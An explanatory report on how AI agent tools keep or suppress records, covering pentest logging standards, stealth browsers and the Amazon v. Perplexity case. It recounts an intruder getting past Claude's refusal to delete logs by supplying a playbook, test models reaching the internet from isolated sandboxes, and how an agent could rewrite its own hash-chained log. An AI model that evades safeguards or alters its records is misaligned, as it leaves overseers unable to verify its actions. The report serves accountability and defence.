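# Stealth modes and accountability in dual-use AI agent tools

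## What an AI agent records and who can switch the records off

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. They can run commands, open web pages, and read and write files. Some agent tools offer a stealth mode, a setting that makes the agent harder for its target to notice or reduces the records it leaves. Security testers and people who handle confidential material have lawful reasons to want one, but intruders want the same settings. Missing records make it harder to work out later what an agent did and on whose orders.

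The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. The target is the system, website or person the agent acts on. An overseer is anyone entitled to check the operator's conduct, such as a client, an employer, the company that provides the model, a regulator or a court.

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, by the software developer Willison (2025), describes an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, some of which requests actions that a surrounding program carries out. The program feeds each result back to the model, which then produces its next request, until the task ends. Every command and result therefore passes through the model, and whoever hosts the model receives both.

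Agent software of this sort is dual-use, meaning that it serves both lawful work, such as authorised security testing, and harmful work, such as intrusion. The same loop can list a server's weak points for a hired tester or a thief. The difference is permission, which is recorded outside the software in the rules of engagement, a written agreement that fixes what a tester may attack, when and how. An intruder into Mexican government networks exploited this gap. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the intruder asked Anthropic's model Claude for a penetration test (an authorised attack meant to find flaws) of the federal tax authority. Claude balked at added instructions to delete logs and command history. The intruder stopped arguing, supplied a detailed playbook instead, and got past the safeguards.

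### One command in five places

Suppose a firm hires a security tester, who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to run a single command that lists the network services on one of the firm's servers.

The local transcript is the agent software's file of prompts, commands and results, stored on the operator's machine. Claude Code keeps this file as unencrypted text for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, and the user can change the period. The transcript is the fullest of the five records because it holds the tester's instruction, the command and the server's reply. It is also the record the operator controls most. Users can run some sessions without saving them, an option that the blogger tsukuboshi, in *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, suggests for shared machines. However, an employer may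 have access to a second copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance service that keeps copies of local sessions for six years by default.

Telemetry is usage data that software sends back to its maker. Claude Code's telemetry covers data such as response times, reliability and patterns of use, but not code or file paths, so it would show that someone was using the tool and very little about the scan. Users can turn it off. Anthropic explains that administrators can also send usage data from everyone in the organisation to their own collector, which gives the employer a record too. Before the agent fetches a web page, a safety check sends Anthropic the site's hostname, though not the full address. The hostname alone may reveal the client of a tester bound to secrecy. This check has a separate off switch.

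The company that runs the model keeps the provider log, a record of prompts, responses and safety flags. OpenAI stores all of these for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic's standard for commercial users of Claude Code is 30 days. Customers cannot turn this log off themselves. They have to ask the provider for an exemption such as zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. If the operator runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own machines, there is no provider log.

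Many operators reach a model through a cloud company, and their account there is a fourth place to look for records. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a record of account activity that starts automatically, covers the past 90 days and is unaffected by the customer's other log settings. This history includes calls to a model through Bedrock's "runtime" address by default. Calls through another address, "mantle", are logged only if the customer turns logging on, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. The sample entry in that document shows the caller, the time, the network address and the model, but no prompt text. Full prompts and responses go into a separate log, which the customer stores. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists this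 log as off by default.

The last possible source of records is the target. The scanned server or its firewall may log the time and network address of each incoming connection, but not the prompt that led to it. The tester has no setting that turns these logs off, and an intruder can remove them only by gaining enough access to tamper with them.

| Place of record | What it holds about the scan | Who controls it | Default | Who can switch it off |
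|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local transcript | Instruction, command and result | Operator | On, 30 days in Claude Code | The user |
| Telemetry | Performance and usage figures | Tool maker | On with a direct connection to Anthropic, usually off through other cloud platforms | The user or an administrator |
| Provider log | Prompts, responses and safety flags | Model provider | On, commonly 30 days | The provider, by granting an exemption |
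| Cloud account: event history | Caller, time and model | Cloud company | On for Bedrock's runtime address, off for mantle | Nobody for runtime calls; for mantle calls the customer decides |
| Cloud account: full log of model calls | Prompts and responses | Customer | Off | The customer |
| Target's own logs | Incoming connections | Target | Varies | The target, or an intruder who tampers |

Several rows of the table depend on how the tester reaches the model. If the tester uses Claude through Bedrock, Claude Code's telemetry is normally off by default, AWS rather than Anthropic processes the data, and the customer's account holds a full log only if someone enabled it. Gaps in the record can therefore arise without anyone wanting secrecy, so an overseer who finds one should check the defaults before suspecting concealment.

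It also matters who writes each record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and that the agent under control often records its own approvals. In the scan, the tester writes neither the provider log nor the target's logs, so both can contradict a local transcript that someone has edited.

### Hiding from the target and hiding from the overseer

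People use "stealth" for two different things, and an agent can have either without the other.

An agent can hide from its target and still keep a complete record for its overseer. In the earlier scan example, the firm's managers have ordered the test without telling their security staff, and the tester runs the agent quietly to see whether the staff notice. Even if the staff see nothing, the local transcript holds every command, and the tester gives it to the managers at the end.

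The reverse can happen when an agent reads public web pages without disguise. Anthropic lists its web-fetching tool as eligible for zero data retention but adds that website publishers might keep the requested URLs and other request data. When zero retention applies, the site can have a full log of the visits while the provider, barring an exception, has stored nothing.

Claude's objection to the intruder who used it to hack the Mexican government conflated keeping records for the client with staying visible to the target's defenders. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions", it replied, referring to schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and it added that testers have to document what they do. Claude was right about records for the client, but its claim was too strong for the target's defenders, since some authorised tests hide from them by design. The intruder's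 conversation with Claude was itself recorded, and the security company Gambit had a transcript. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts.

### Why people want fewer records, and what records are for

A firm that wants to know whether its staff would catch an intruder learns little from an attack that is easy to spot. The need for a realistic test therefore justifies hiding the attack from the firm's staff, but not getting rid of the tester's transcript.

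Confidentiality is a reason to keep fewer records. The transcript of a security test lists the client's weaknesses, perhaps with working passwords, so anyone who steals it can skip most of the work of breaking in. A journalist who uses an agent to sort leaked documents may put a source's name into a prompt, and each stored copy of that prompt is another place the name could leak from. Records may also be sought in court. OpenAI, in its response to data demands from The New York Times, says that it removes deleted conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". Deleting a conversation therefore gives a user limited protection against a subpoena, and it is safer not to create the record at all.

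Businesses also push AI providers not to keep their data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have responded differently. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) that Anthropic was requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to look for misuse without keeping customers' data.

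However, records also let people discover that something went wrong. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run in isolation. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and a second used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. One of the four dated from January and went unnoticed until August. If its transcripts had expired after 30 days, they would have been gone for months before anyone looked for them.

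Records also help establish who did what. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who installed agents on someone else's server and ran intrusions from it. The agents' local transcripts, which included the attacker's prompts and the tools used, were still on the machine, so investigators could use them to follow the attack.

The same evidence can also show that someone followed the rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. A policy check blocks its first attempt, the agent changes the text, and a human approves the second version. If the log shows only the query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell an approved message from an attempt to get around the rules, and the employee who relied on the approval has no record of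 it.

### Auditability

Auditability means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. It depends on logging, a way to detect changes to the logs, and the ability to reconstruct an incident from them. A record can meet this definition and still be closed to almost everyone, because only authorised parties need access to it.

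Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability, a property of the system, from accountability, the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. They argue that accountability requires auditability, and they break an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Checking a record against a rule may show compliance, show a violation, or leave the matter undecidable. The matter is undecidable whenever the record lacks a field that the rule depends on, however many events the record contains.

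A log can help show whether the scan followed a rule only if it records the facts that the rule depends on. If the rules of engagement list the servers that the tester may touch, an overseer needs the address of the scanned server to check the command against the list. The local transcript and the provider log contain that address. The cloud account's event history has only the caller, the time and the model, so its 90 days of unalterable entries about model calls could not show whether the scan was allowed.

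Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how auditors gather and keep evidence rather than as a sixth question. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) tries to build this limit into the records, which it says should be "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy", with a different view for each role. Auditors would see permissions and policy versions. A person affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy. This division seems sensible, but someone still has to hold the full record from which the views are drawn.

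### Encryption, keys and hash functions

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

Encryption protects a log only from people who don't have the key. Anthropic encrypts the disks that store data from its API, the interface through which programs reach its models. This protects the data if a disk is stolen, but it doesn't stop a company that can unlock its own disks from reading them. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can manage the keys themselves.

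A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a sound modern function. If the tester sends the client the transcript's fingerprint on the day of the test, the client can check months later that the transcript has not changed since, without having read it in the meantime. This check cannot detect commands that the agent never recorded.

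## Security tests that hide from the target but not from the client

A red team is a group of testers who imitate a real attacker to find out whether the target's defenders notice an attack and how they respond. The testers usually don't warn the defenders.

Defenders can recognise a test even when nobody has warned them about it. *AttackMate* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for scripting realistic attacks, points out that many attack-emulation tools leave distinctive traces in log data because of their design, so it is often easy to tell that the activity came from a program rather than a person. Defenders who catch a test this way have learned to recognise the tool, and they may still miss a human intruder.

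Going unnoticed is also a test result. *Security Logging and Monitoring Failures* (2021), by the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists penetration tests that trigger no alerts as one sign of poor monitoring. To see which actions the defenders missed, the client has to compare the tester's record of each action with the defenders' alerts. Without that record, the client can't tell whether the defenders missed the tester's actions or the tester did nothing.

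### One engagement, record by record

Suppose the firm whose managers order a test without telling their security staff now lets the tester's agent break in, rather than just list network services. In November 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released the *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* for judging the evidence from AI-run penetration tests. It covers most of the records that such a test should leave, though some of its requirements apply only to the higher grades of assurance.

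Before the test begins, the firm signs an authorisation. It states who is giving permission, the legal or contractual basis, the systems in scope, the permitted hours and the rules of engagement. Where relevant, it also records the network addresses the agent will work from and the consent of any cloud company whose machines the agent may reach. Anything the agent does beyond these limits is unauthorised, even if the result is valuable. The document protects the tester as much as the firm, because without it a successful test looks like a criminal intrusion.

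Some products add a technical check. AWS Security Agent, a commercial testing agent, will not start a penetration test until the customer proves ownership of the target by adding an entry to the domain's DNS records or serving a given string from the site. According to AWS's *security guidance*, the network then blocks requests to any address the customer has not specified. A website's owner might not be allowed to test every system behind it, and AWS leaves it to the customer to determine that.

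The managers also have to decide whom to tell. Testers call this de-confliction, and the Cloud Security Alliance requires a statement of whether the defenders know about the test, along with a contact who can tell test activity from a live incident. Suppose the night shift reports an odd login. The contact compares its time and source address with the agent's log. If they match, the defenders did well and can stand down. If they don't, a real intruder may be in the network, and the worst mistake would be to dismiss the login as part of the test. The traces on the server may not be enough to tell a tester from an intruder, because testers and criminals who use the same agents can leave similar ones.

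The log is useful here only if the contact can read it straight away, because a log that the vendor sends several days later doesn't help the night shift. Terra Security, which sells AI penetration tests, argues in *AI Pentesting Guardrails* that when something changes unexpectedly during a test, the client's first question is "what did the agent just do".

While the agent works, the testing system keeps the main record, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls the Agent Execution Record. It covers each use of a model, tool or credential, each change of privilege or scope, and each material change to the target, with the time and the component responsible. The agent may stay hidden from the defenders for weeks, but if logging fails beyond a declared tolerance, it must suspend the attack until oversight returns.

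Orders to stop also go into the record. If a manager orders a halt at 14:03 and the payroll server crashes at 14:05, whether the tester is to blame may depend on whether the agent received the order and obeyed it. The standard therefore treats the order, its delivery, its enforcement and its effect as separate facts. It also forbids treating a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened.

After the test, the tester cleans up, because an intruder could use any accounts, tunnels or access tokens that the agent may have created and left in place. The standard requires a list of these access points that gives the status of each one (revoked, expired, removed, changed by the target's owner, or kept with a named owner and an end date), who was responsible, and how to verify the status. A careful intruder also removes accounts and files before leaving, but a red team gives its client the list.

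The final report gives each confirmed flaw an identifier and, usually, steps for a competent third party to reproduce it without the agent. The agent's own claim of success does not count as confirmation. Someone else has to reproduce the flaw or, where repeating the attack would be unsafe, check evidence captured at the time. A short report is poor evidence that a network is secure, so if the test confirmed no flaws, the report must set out what the agent tried and what it left untested.

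### What attack frameworks and bank tests record

Red teams kept detailed records long before they had AI agents. Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation framework, runs through a "team server", the machine from which testers control the computers they have broken into. The server logs the testers' commands and their output, with the date and time. The software can use these logs to produce a timeline of the operation and a report on each compromised computer, including fingerprints of the files the testers put on its disk. Defenders can use the report after the test to check what their sensors should have caught.

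Mythic, an open-source framework, stores each task in a database with the name of the tester who issued it. It also tracks what the task left on the target, such as new files and processes. Both frameworks let testers disguise their traffic from the target, so for years the same software has offered stealth towards the target and a full record for the client. The weakness is that the testers keep this record on their own server, and whoever runs the server can delete its files. That includes criminals using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike.

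These frameworks did not have to account for agents that choose their own commands. A log that ties a command to a named tester explains fairly well why it was run, but not if a model chose it. *COAST*, a scheme from the testing firm Securify for grading the autonomy of security tools, adds a separate set of audit levels for systems that generate their own reasoning, because that reasoning is lost unless the system logs it. Such a log helps an overseer follow the agent's decisions, although the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

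TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for supervised red-team tests of financial institutions. A small control team inside the institution and test managers from the supervising authority know about the test, but the institution's defenders do not. Since 2025 the framework has followed the detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and the testers report to the control team and the test managers at least weekly. Within four weeks of the end of the attack, the testers submit a report that includes the attack paths that worked, those that failed, and any help the control team gave them.

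After the defenders are told about the test, they write their own report, and the two sides replay the attack together. The bank can then check the testers' report against an account by people who had no hand in it. If the defenders recorded an intrusion on a day when the testers' report has nothing, somebody has to explain the discrepancy.

### The OWASP standard

In April 2026 OWASP published the first version (0.1.0) of a standard for autonomous penetration testing platforms. The project's overview, *APTS*, sorts 173 requirements into three tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, meant to ensure that the platform stays in scope, stops on command and provides an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 for full transparency, tamper-proof records and findings that others can verify. Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous operation. Each requirement is either a MUST (an obligation)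 or a SHOULD (a recommendation).

Five of the requirements in OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) bear most directly on stealth and records.

| Requirement | Title | Tier | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL-005 | Mandatory Logging and Human-Reviewable Audit Trail | 1 | MUST |
| AR-012 | Tamper-Evident Logging with Hash Chains | 1 | MUST |
| AR-020 | Audit Trail Isolation from the Agent Runtime | 2 | MUST |
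| SC-016 | Evidence Preservation and Automated Cleanup | 2 | MUST |
| AL-027 | Evasion and Stealth Mode Governance | 3 | SHOULD |

Logging is required from the lowest tier, while the governance of stealth (AL-027) is a recommendation at the highest. This makes some sense, since a platform without logs is a problem whether or not it hides its activity. But a vendor can offer a stealth mode and meet every requirement in Tiers 1 and 2 without ever considering AL-027. The general rules on scope and rules of engagement, which start at Tier 1, still apply to a hidden test, but a client who wants rules specific to evasion has to ask for AL-027.

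The gap between AR-012 and AR-020 seems more serious. In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But a program that can rewrite the entire log can also recompute all the fingerprints, and nobody can detect the change unless someone else holds a copy of an original fingerprint. Keeping the log away from the agent prevents this, but it is required only at Tier 2. A Tier 1 platform could therefore keep a chained log that its own agent can replace. The client might accept this for a noisy test, because the target's logs offer a check. In a hidden test the target may have noticed very little, so Tier 2 looks like the sensible minimum.

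SC-016 puts preservation and clean-up into a single requirement. Keeping them together is practical because the files that a tester must remove from the target are often the evidence of what the tester did there. If a clean-up script runs before anyone has copied those files, the client is left with a gap in the record.

OWASP is less strict about complete logs than AL-005 might suggest. It requires some log at every tier, and a step-by-step audit log is a Tier 2 MUST. But AL-023, "Complete Audit Trail and Forensic Reconstruction", is another Tier 3 SHOULD, so OWASP only recommends a log from which an investigator could rebuild the whole operation.

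### How the Cloud Security Alliance's standard differs

The Cloud Security Alliance describes OWASP's standard as governing whether a platform can be trusted to operate, and its own as governing whether anyone can rely on the results. The Alliance's standard therefore deals extensively with coverage. An agent that finds only half of a firm's servers and tests all of those has not covered everything, so for the higher grades the evaluator must measure coverage against a list that the agent did not draw up alone.

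Both OWASP and the Alliance ask everyone for a record, but ask for an independent record only from those who want more trust. Under the Alliance's standard, every claim requires preserved logs or other evidence sufficient for an evaluator to review. Only the higher grades require a tamper-evident log that a party or system outside the agent's sole control maintains or countersigns.

The Alliance has no requirement devoted to stealth. The firm and the tester declare in advance whether the defenders know about the test, along with other conditions. The Alliance's standard is also much narrower than a full red-team exercise because it excludes physical attacks, wireless attacks and social engineering, such as deceiving an employee with a false email. Even its most ambitious tier covers only technical attack paths, and the report must disclose this. Many real intruders get in by deceiving someone,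 and a good result under this standard doesn't show whether the firm could stop them.

### Does hiding require more records?

In a noisy test, the firm can check the tester's account against its own alerts. A quiet test is meant to trigger fewer alerts, so the firm depends more on the tester's records, which arguably need to be fuller than in an open test. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* accordingly includes a check on whether an attacking agent logged every action in enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened and why.

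Testers reasonably object that the more complete the log is, the more a thief gains from stealing it. Besides the client's weaknesses and passwords, the log may hold customer records that the agent opened to prove it could access them. With a hosted model, some of these secrets may also end up in the provider's log.

The objection is strong against recording secrets but much weaker against recording actions. To check that the agent stayed in scope, the firm needs to know which account it used, on which server and when, but not the account's password. The Cloud Security Alliance makes the same distinction in its execution record, which identifies each credential by a non-secret label and stores fingerprints of each event's inputs and results. Testers must also redact secrets and personal data as they capture them, so that there is no full copy to steal. OWASP makes the handling of sensitive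 evidence a Tier 1 MUST.

Securify uses one scale to grade how much of an agent's reasoning an auditor can reconstruct and another to grade where client data may go. The second scale applies to every tool, since even a simple scanner can send a client's data to an outside service. Separate grades help buyers because a tool with an excellent audit trail may still handle passwords insecurely.

Redaction doesn't fully address the testers' concerns. A fingerprint can show that disputed evidence is unaltered only if someone still has the evidence, so someone must keep a sensitive copy. A fingerprint also hides a short password poorly, because a thief can fingerprint likely passwords until one matches. Automatic redaction also misses some secrets. According to *Evidence boundaries and redaction defaults* (2026), the testing tool RAPTOR now removes common secrets from its web-scanner history and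 model logs by default, and operators must opt in to see exact values. This is a good default, but it could well miss a secret in an unusual format.

Cleaning the saved log also doesn't affect text that the agent has already sent to a model. To address this, the Cloud Security Alliance requires the tester to declare every destination for the client's data, including model providers and telemetry, with the country, the retention period and any redaction. A client who objects can then refuse before the test starts.

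Hidden tests therefore need more records of actions, but not of secrets. Even for actions, a longer log is not much use by itself, because a tester who went out of scope and wants to conceal it can leave those actions out of a long log as easily as a short one. A record that the agent does not control, such as a capture of the traffic between the agent and the target, would expose them. For its higher grades, the Alliance requires the evidence that confirms a flaw to come through a path outside the agent's control. Extending this method to the whole attack would give the client a second record of a hidden test, but it would also create another file worth stealing.

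### Who enforces the standards

For most tests, only the client checks whether the vendor conforms to the OWASP standard. OWASP has no certification body, requires no outside audit, and accepts a vendor's assessment of its own platform. The standard is still at version 0.1.0, and OWASP classes it as an incubator project. Astra, a testing vendor that helps lead the project, acknowledges that self-assessment allows vendors to make unverified claims of conformance. It also presents the numbered requirements as a basis for "contractually enforceable conformance claims", which seems the more promising route because a client can sue a vendor that fails to meet AR-020 if their contract names it.

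The Cloud Security Alliance plans a stricter system, in which an evaluator independent of the vendor signs the results for the higher grades and a public register shows which claims are still valid. But when the Alliance released its standard on 4 November 2026, it had published none of the companion documents that evaluators need. Nobody may issue a certificate until the three essential ones are published.

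Vendors have had a large part in both standards. SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026) traces OWASP's standard to an initiative by Astra, and the Alliance credits four lead authors and contributors, all of whom work for Terra Security. Their involvement is a reason to have someone else check compliance, but not to dismiss the requirements, since people who build these systems know where they fail. The Alliance's own text bars anyone from presenting a standard as neutral if a market participant wrote or controls it.

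Under DORA, authorities select the banks and other financial firms that must undergo these tests, normally at least every three years. Afterwards, they attest that the documentation shows the test met the requirements, so a bank with poor records must answer to a supervisor. Other clients can start from OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist*, which lists sample records to request from a vendor but creates no new requirements, and they have to write the answers into the contract themselves.

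## Browser agents that pass as human visitors

A browser agent opens web pages, reads them, clicks links and fills in forms on a user's behalf. Many website owners want to block these agents, or at least to know when they visit, but several companies sell browsers that make an agent look like a person. This is stealth towards the target, but unlike a firm that orders a hidden security test, the website's owner usually hasn't agreed to it.

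### How websites recognise automated visitors

With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, which names the browser and its version. Any program can send Chrome's string, so it is weak evidence of which browser is in use. Websites therefore check the browser fingerprint, a set of details such as the installed fonts and the way the machine draws graphics. A browser on a rented server often has an unusual fingerprint, and its network address may belong to a data centre, while human visitors usually connect from home or by phone. Some sites also watch for behaviour too fast or too regular for a person. Sites may give a visitor they suspect is a program a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

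None of these signs is conclusive. An agent is especially hard to spot when it works inside the user's own browser, on their computer and home connection, because most of the signs are then genuine. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an agent of this kind. Amazon told a court that "numerous" engineers and other skilled employees had to analyse network traffic and browser data to tell Comet's fingerprint from those of ordinary customers, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

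### What the vendors promise

Browser Use rents out cloud browsers with stealth on by default. Its *Introduction Stealth* promises agents "access to all websites", although the company concedes elsewhere that it can't guarantee access to every site. The company reports that its browsers got through on 90.5% of visits to 100 protected sites, while headless Chrome (Chrome running without a visible window) gets through 3% of the time. The company picked the sites, which may inflate its ranking among vendors, but a gap this wide suggests that the disguise works on many of the sites.

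Browserbase, a competitor, has changed its vocabulary. *Advanced Stealth is now available for Scale Plan customers* (2025) announced a custom version of Chrome that was less likely to be flagged as a bot. The old address of the company's stealth-mode documentation now leads to a description of "Identity", in which Browserbase presents agents as "legitimate, authorized participants". Its current product, Verified, has browser fingerprints that partner bot-protection companies recognise and let through. This is not quite a disguise, since the partners know what they are admitting, but the owner of a particular website may not have agreed to it.

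Hyperbrowser sells a standard and an "ultra" stealth mode, and Anchor Browser's *Extra Stealth Mode* advertises behaviour that mimics real users.

| Service | Stealth towards websites | Stated condition for using it | Session recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | Verified browser | Scale plan | On by default; the customer can turn it off on any plan |
| Browser Use | On by default in cloud browsers | Any plan | Optional in the open-source version, through an outside service |
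| Hyperbrowser | Standard and "ultra" modes | For standard mode, a setting the customer chooses | Video recordings available |

These vendors restrict stealth by price, if at all. Anchor Browser reserves Extra Stealth for its Growth plan, while Browser Use's *Stealth Browsers* offers "full stealth on every plan". Browserbase advises customers to review a site's terms of service before sending an agent there, but its documentation describes no check on who the customer is or what the agent will do. AWS's security-testing agent, by contrast, won't start until the customer proves ownership of the target. A shopping agent couldn't pass that test, because its user doesn't own the shop, but a vendor could still check the customer's identity.

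The recordings exist mainly to help customers find faults in their agents, so customers control them. Browserbase logs and records every session unless the customer opts out when creating it. According to Browserbase, this choice can't be reversed for that session, which will have no replay and an empty log. Browserbase's *Zero Data Retention* explains that someone can still watch the session live, and that files the agent downloads or uploads are handled separately. Other services leave recording off by default. Scrapeless' *Session Replay* gives "false" as the default for recordings requested by a program, and AWS's *Browser session recording* describes a recording that the customer sets up and keeps in its own storage.

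A Browserbase customer on the right plan can therefore hide an agent from a website and leave no session recording with the vendor. The company sensibly suggests turning recording off for sessions that handle passwords. But a record of a session in which an agent logs in to someone's account would be especially useful if the account holder later disputed a purchase.

### Who needs to look human?

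Some people would benefit a great deal from an agent that websites don't block. A blind shopper may find it easier to tell an agent what to buy than to work through a cluttered page with a screen reader. A retailer may want to test its checkout as customers see it. An account holder may want an agent to download a year of invoices.

Not all of these uses justify a disguise. The retailer can configure its own bot protection to admit the tester, and agents have no reason to hide from a site that welcomes them. The hard case is a customer with a valid account on a site that refuses to serve the agent they chose.

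People with worse intentions can use the same products. Browser Use changes the fingerprint between sessions, so one operator can look like many visitors, which is useful for opening fake accounts in bulk. Automated visits can also distort advertising. Amazon bills advertisers for ads shown to people and says it must first filter out views by agents. Deliberately generating such views to collect or waste advertisers' money would be fraud.

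The best-documented abuse in the legal record is scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how the data company hiQ scraped LinkedIn and used fake profiles. A federal appeals court held that scraping public data was not unauthorised access under anti-hacking law. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a judgment for LinkedIn, $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The case shows that breaking a site's terms can be expensive, but because it ended in 2022, it is little evidence of how common abuse is among customers of today's stealth browsers.

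### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon first objected to Perplexity's shopping service in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop. In July 2025 it launched Comet, whose Assistant shops in the customer's own account.

In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) complained that Perplexity's Comet presented itself to Amazon as Google Chrome and that Perplexity refused requests to identify the agent. Amazon put up a technical block in August 2025, and the letter alleges that Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get around it within 24 hours.

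Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart, claiming losses of well over $260,000. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the suit bullying and said that customers were entitled to use an assistant in their own accounts, that Comet stored their login details only on their devices, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising.

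Amazon has a commercial motive. Its advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the sponsored results. But Amazon also has a security argument that would hold even if it sold no advertising. Researchers had found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a web page to make the agent do something its user never intended. If a shop can't tell an agent from a customer, it can't apply extra checks to the agent's purchases.

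In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

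On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and the Assistant is a tool. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but only the browser on the customer's computer contacts Amazon. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

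Amazon had relied on an earlier case, in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. The judges replied that the earlier decision mostly concerned permission and simply assumed that Power Ventures was the one gaining access. They also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalize people for merely using an AI-assisted browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

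The court's decision depended on which machine contacted Amazon, so the borrowed Chrome string seems to have mattered little. The court did not hold that agents may disguise themselves. As Ropes & Gray stress, it left open how it would treat a different design, and it said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. The decision offers limited reassurance to vendors of cloud stealth browsers. Their own servers contact the website, which makes the argument that protected Perplexity much weaker.

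The ruling also creates a problem for customers, who may be the ones breaking Amazon's terms if they are the ones accessing it. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed course, and suggests that action against users may be the more legally appropriate remedy. Such action would surely be unpopular with customers.

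On 18 August, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about which machines contacted Amazon, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling rested. The dispute remains open in late 2026, and the injunction from the March order is not in force.

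Amazon has acted against other agents without waiting for a verdict. In September it began blocking Meta's assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. But Muse users saw a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits.

### Signed agent identity

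Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove to a website which service it comes from. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching published key can check.

The agent's service signs parts of each web request, including the name of the site it is visiting, and adds an expiry time. The site looks up the service's published key and uses it to check the signature against the request. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key recently signed this request for this site. An impostor can copy a user-agent string in seconds but would need the private key to forge the signature.

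Browserbase, which offers Web Bot Auth in beta, explains that a valid signature doesn't grant access or sign the agent in to an account. Each site applies its own policy. The signature also can't show whether the user approved a particular purchase or whether the agent is following instructions that someone planted on a web page.

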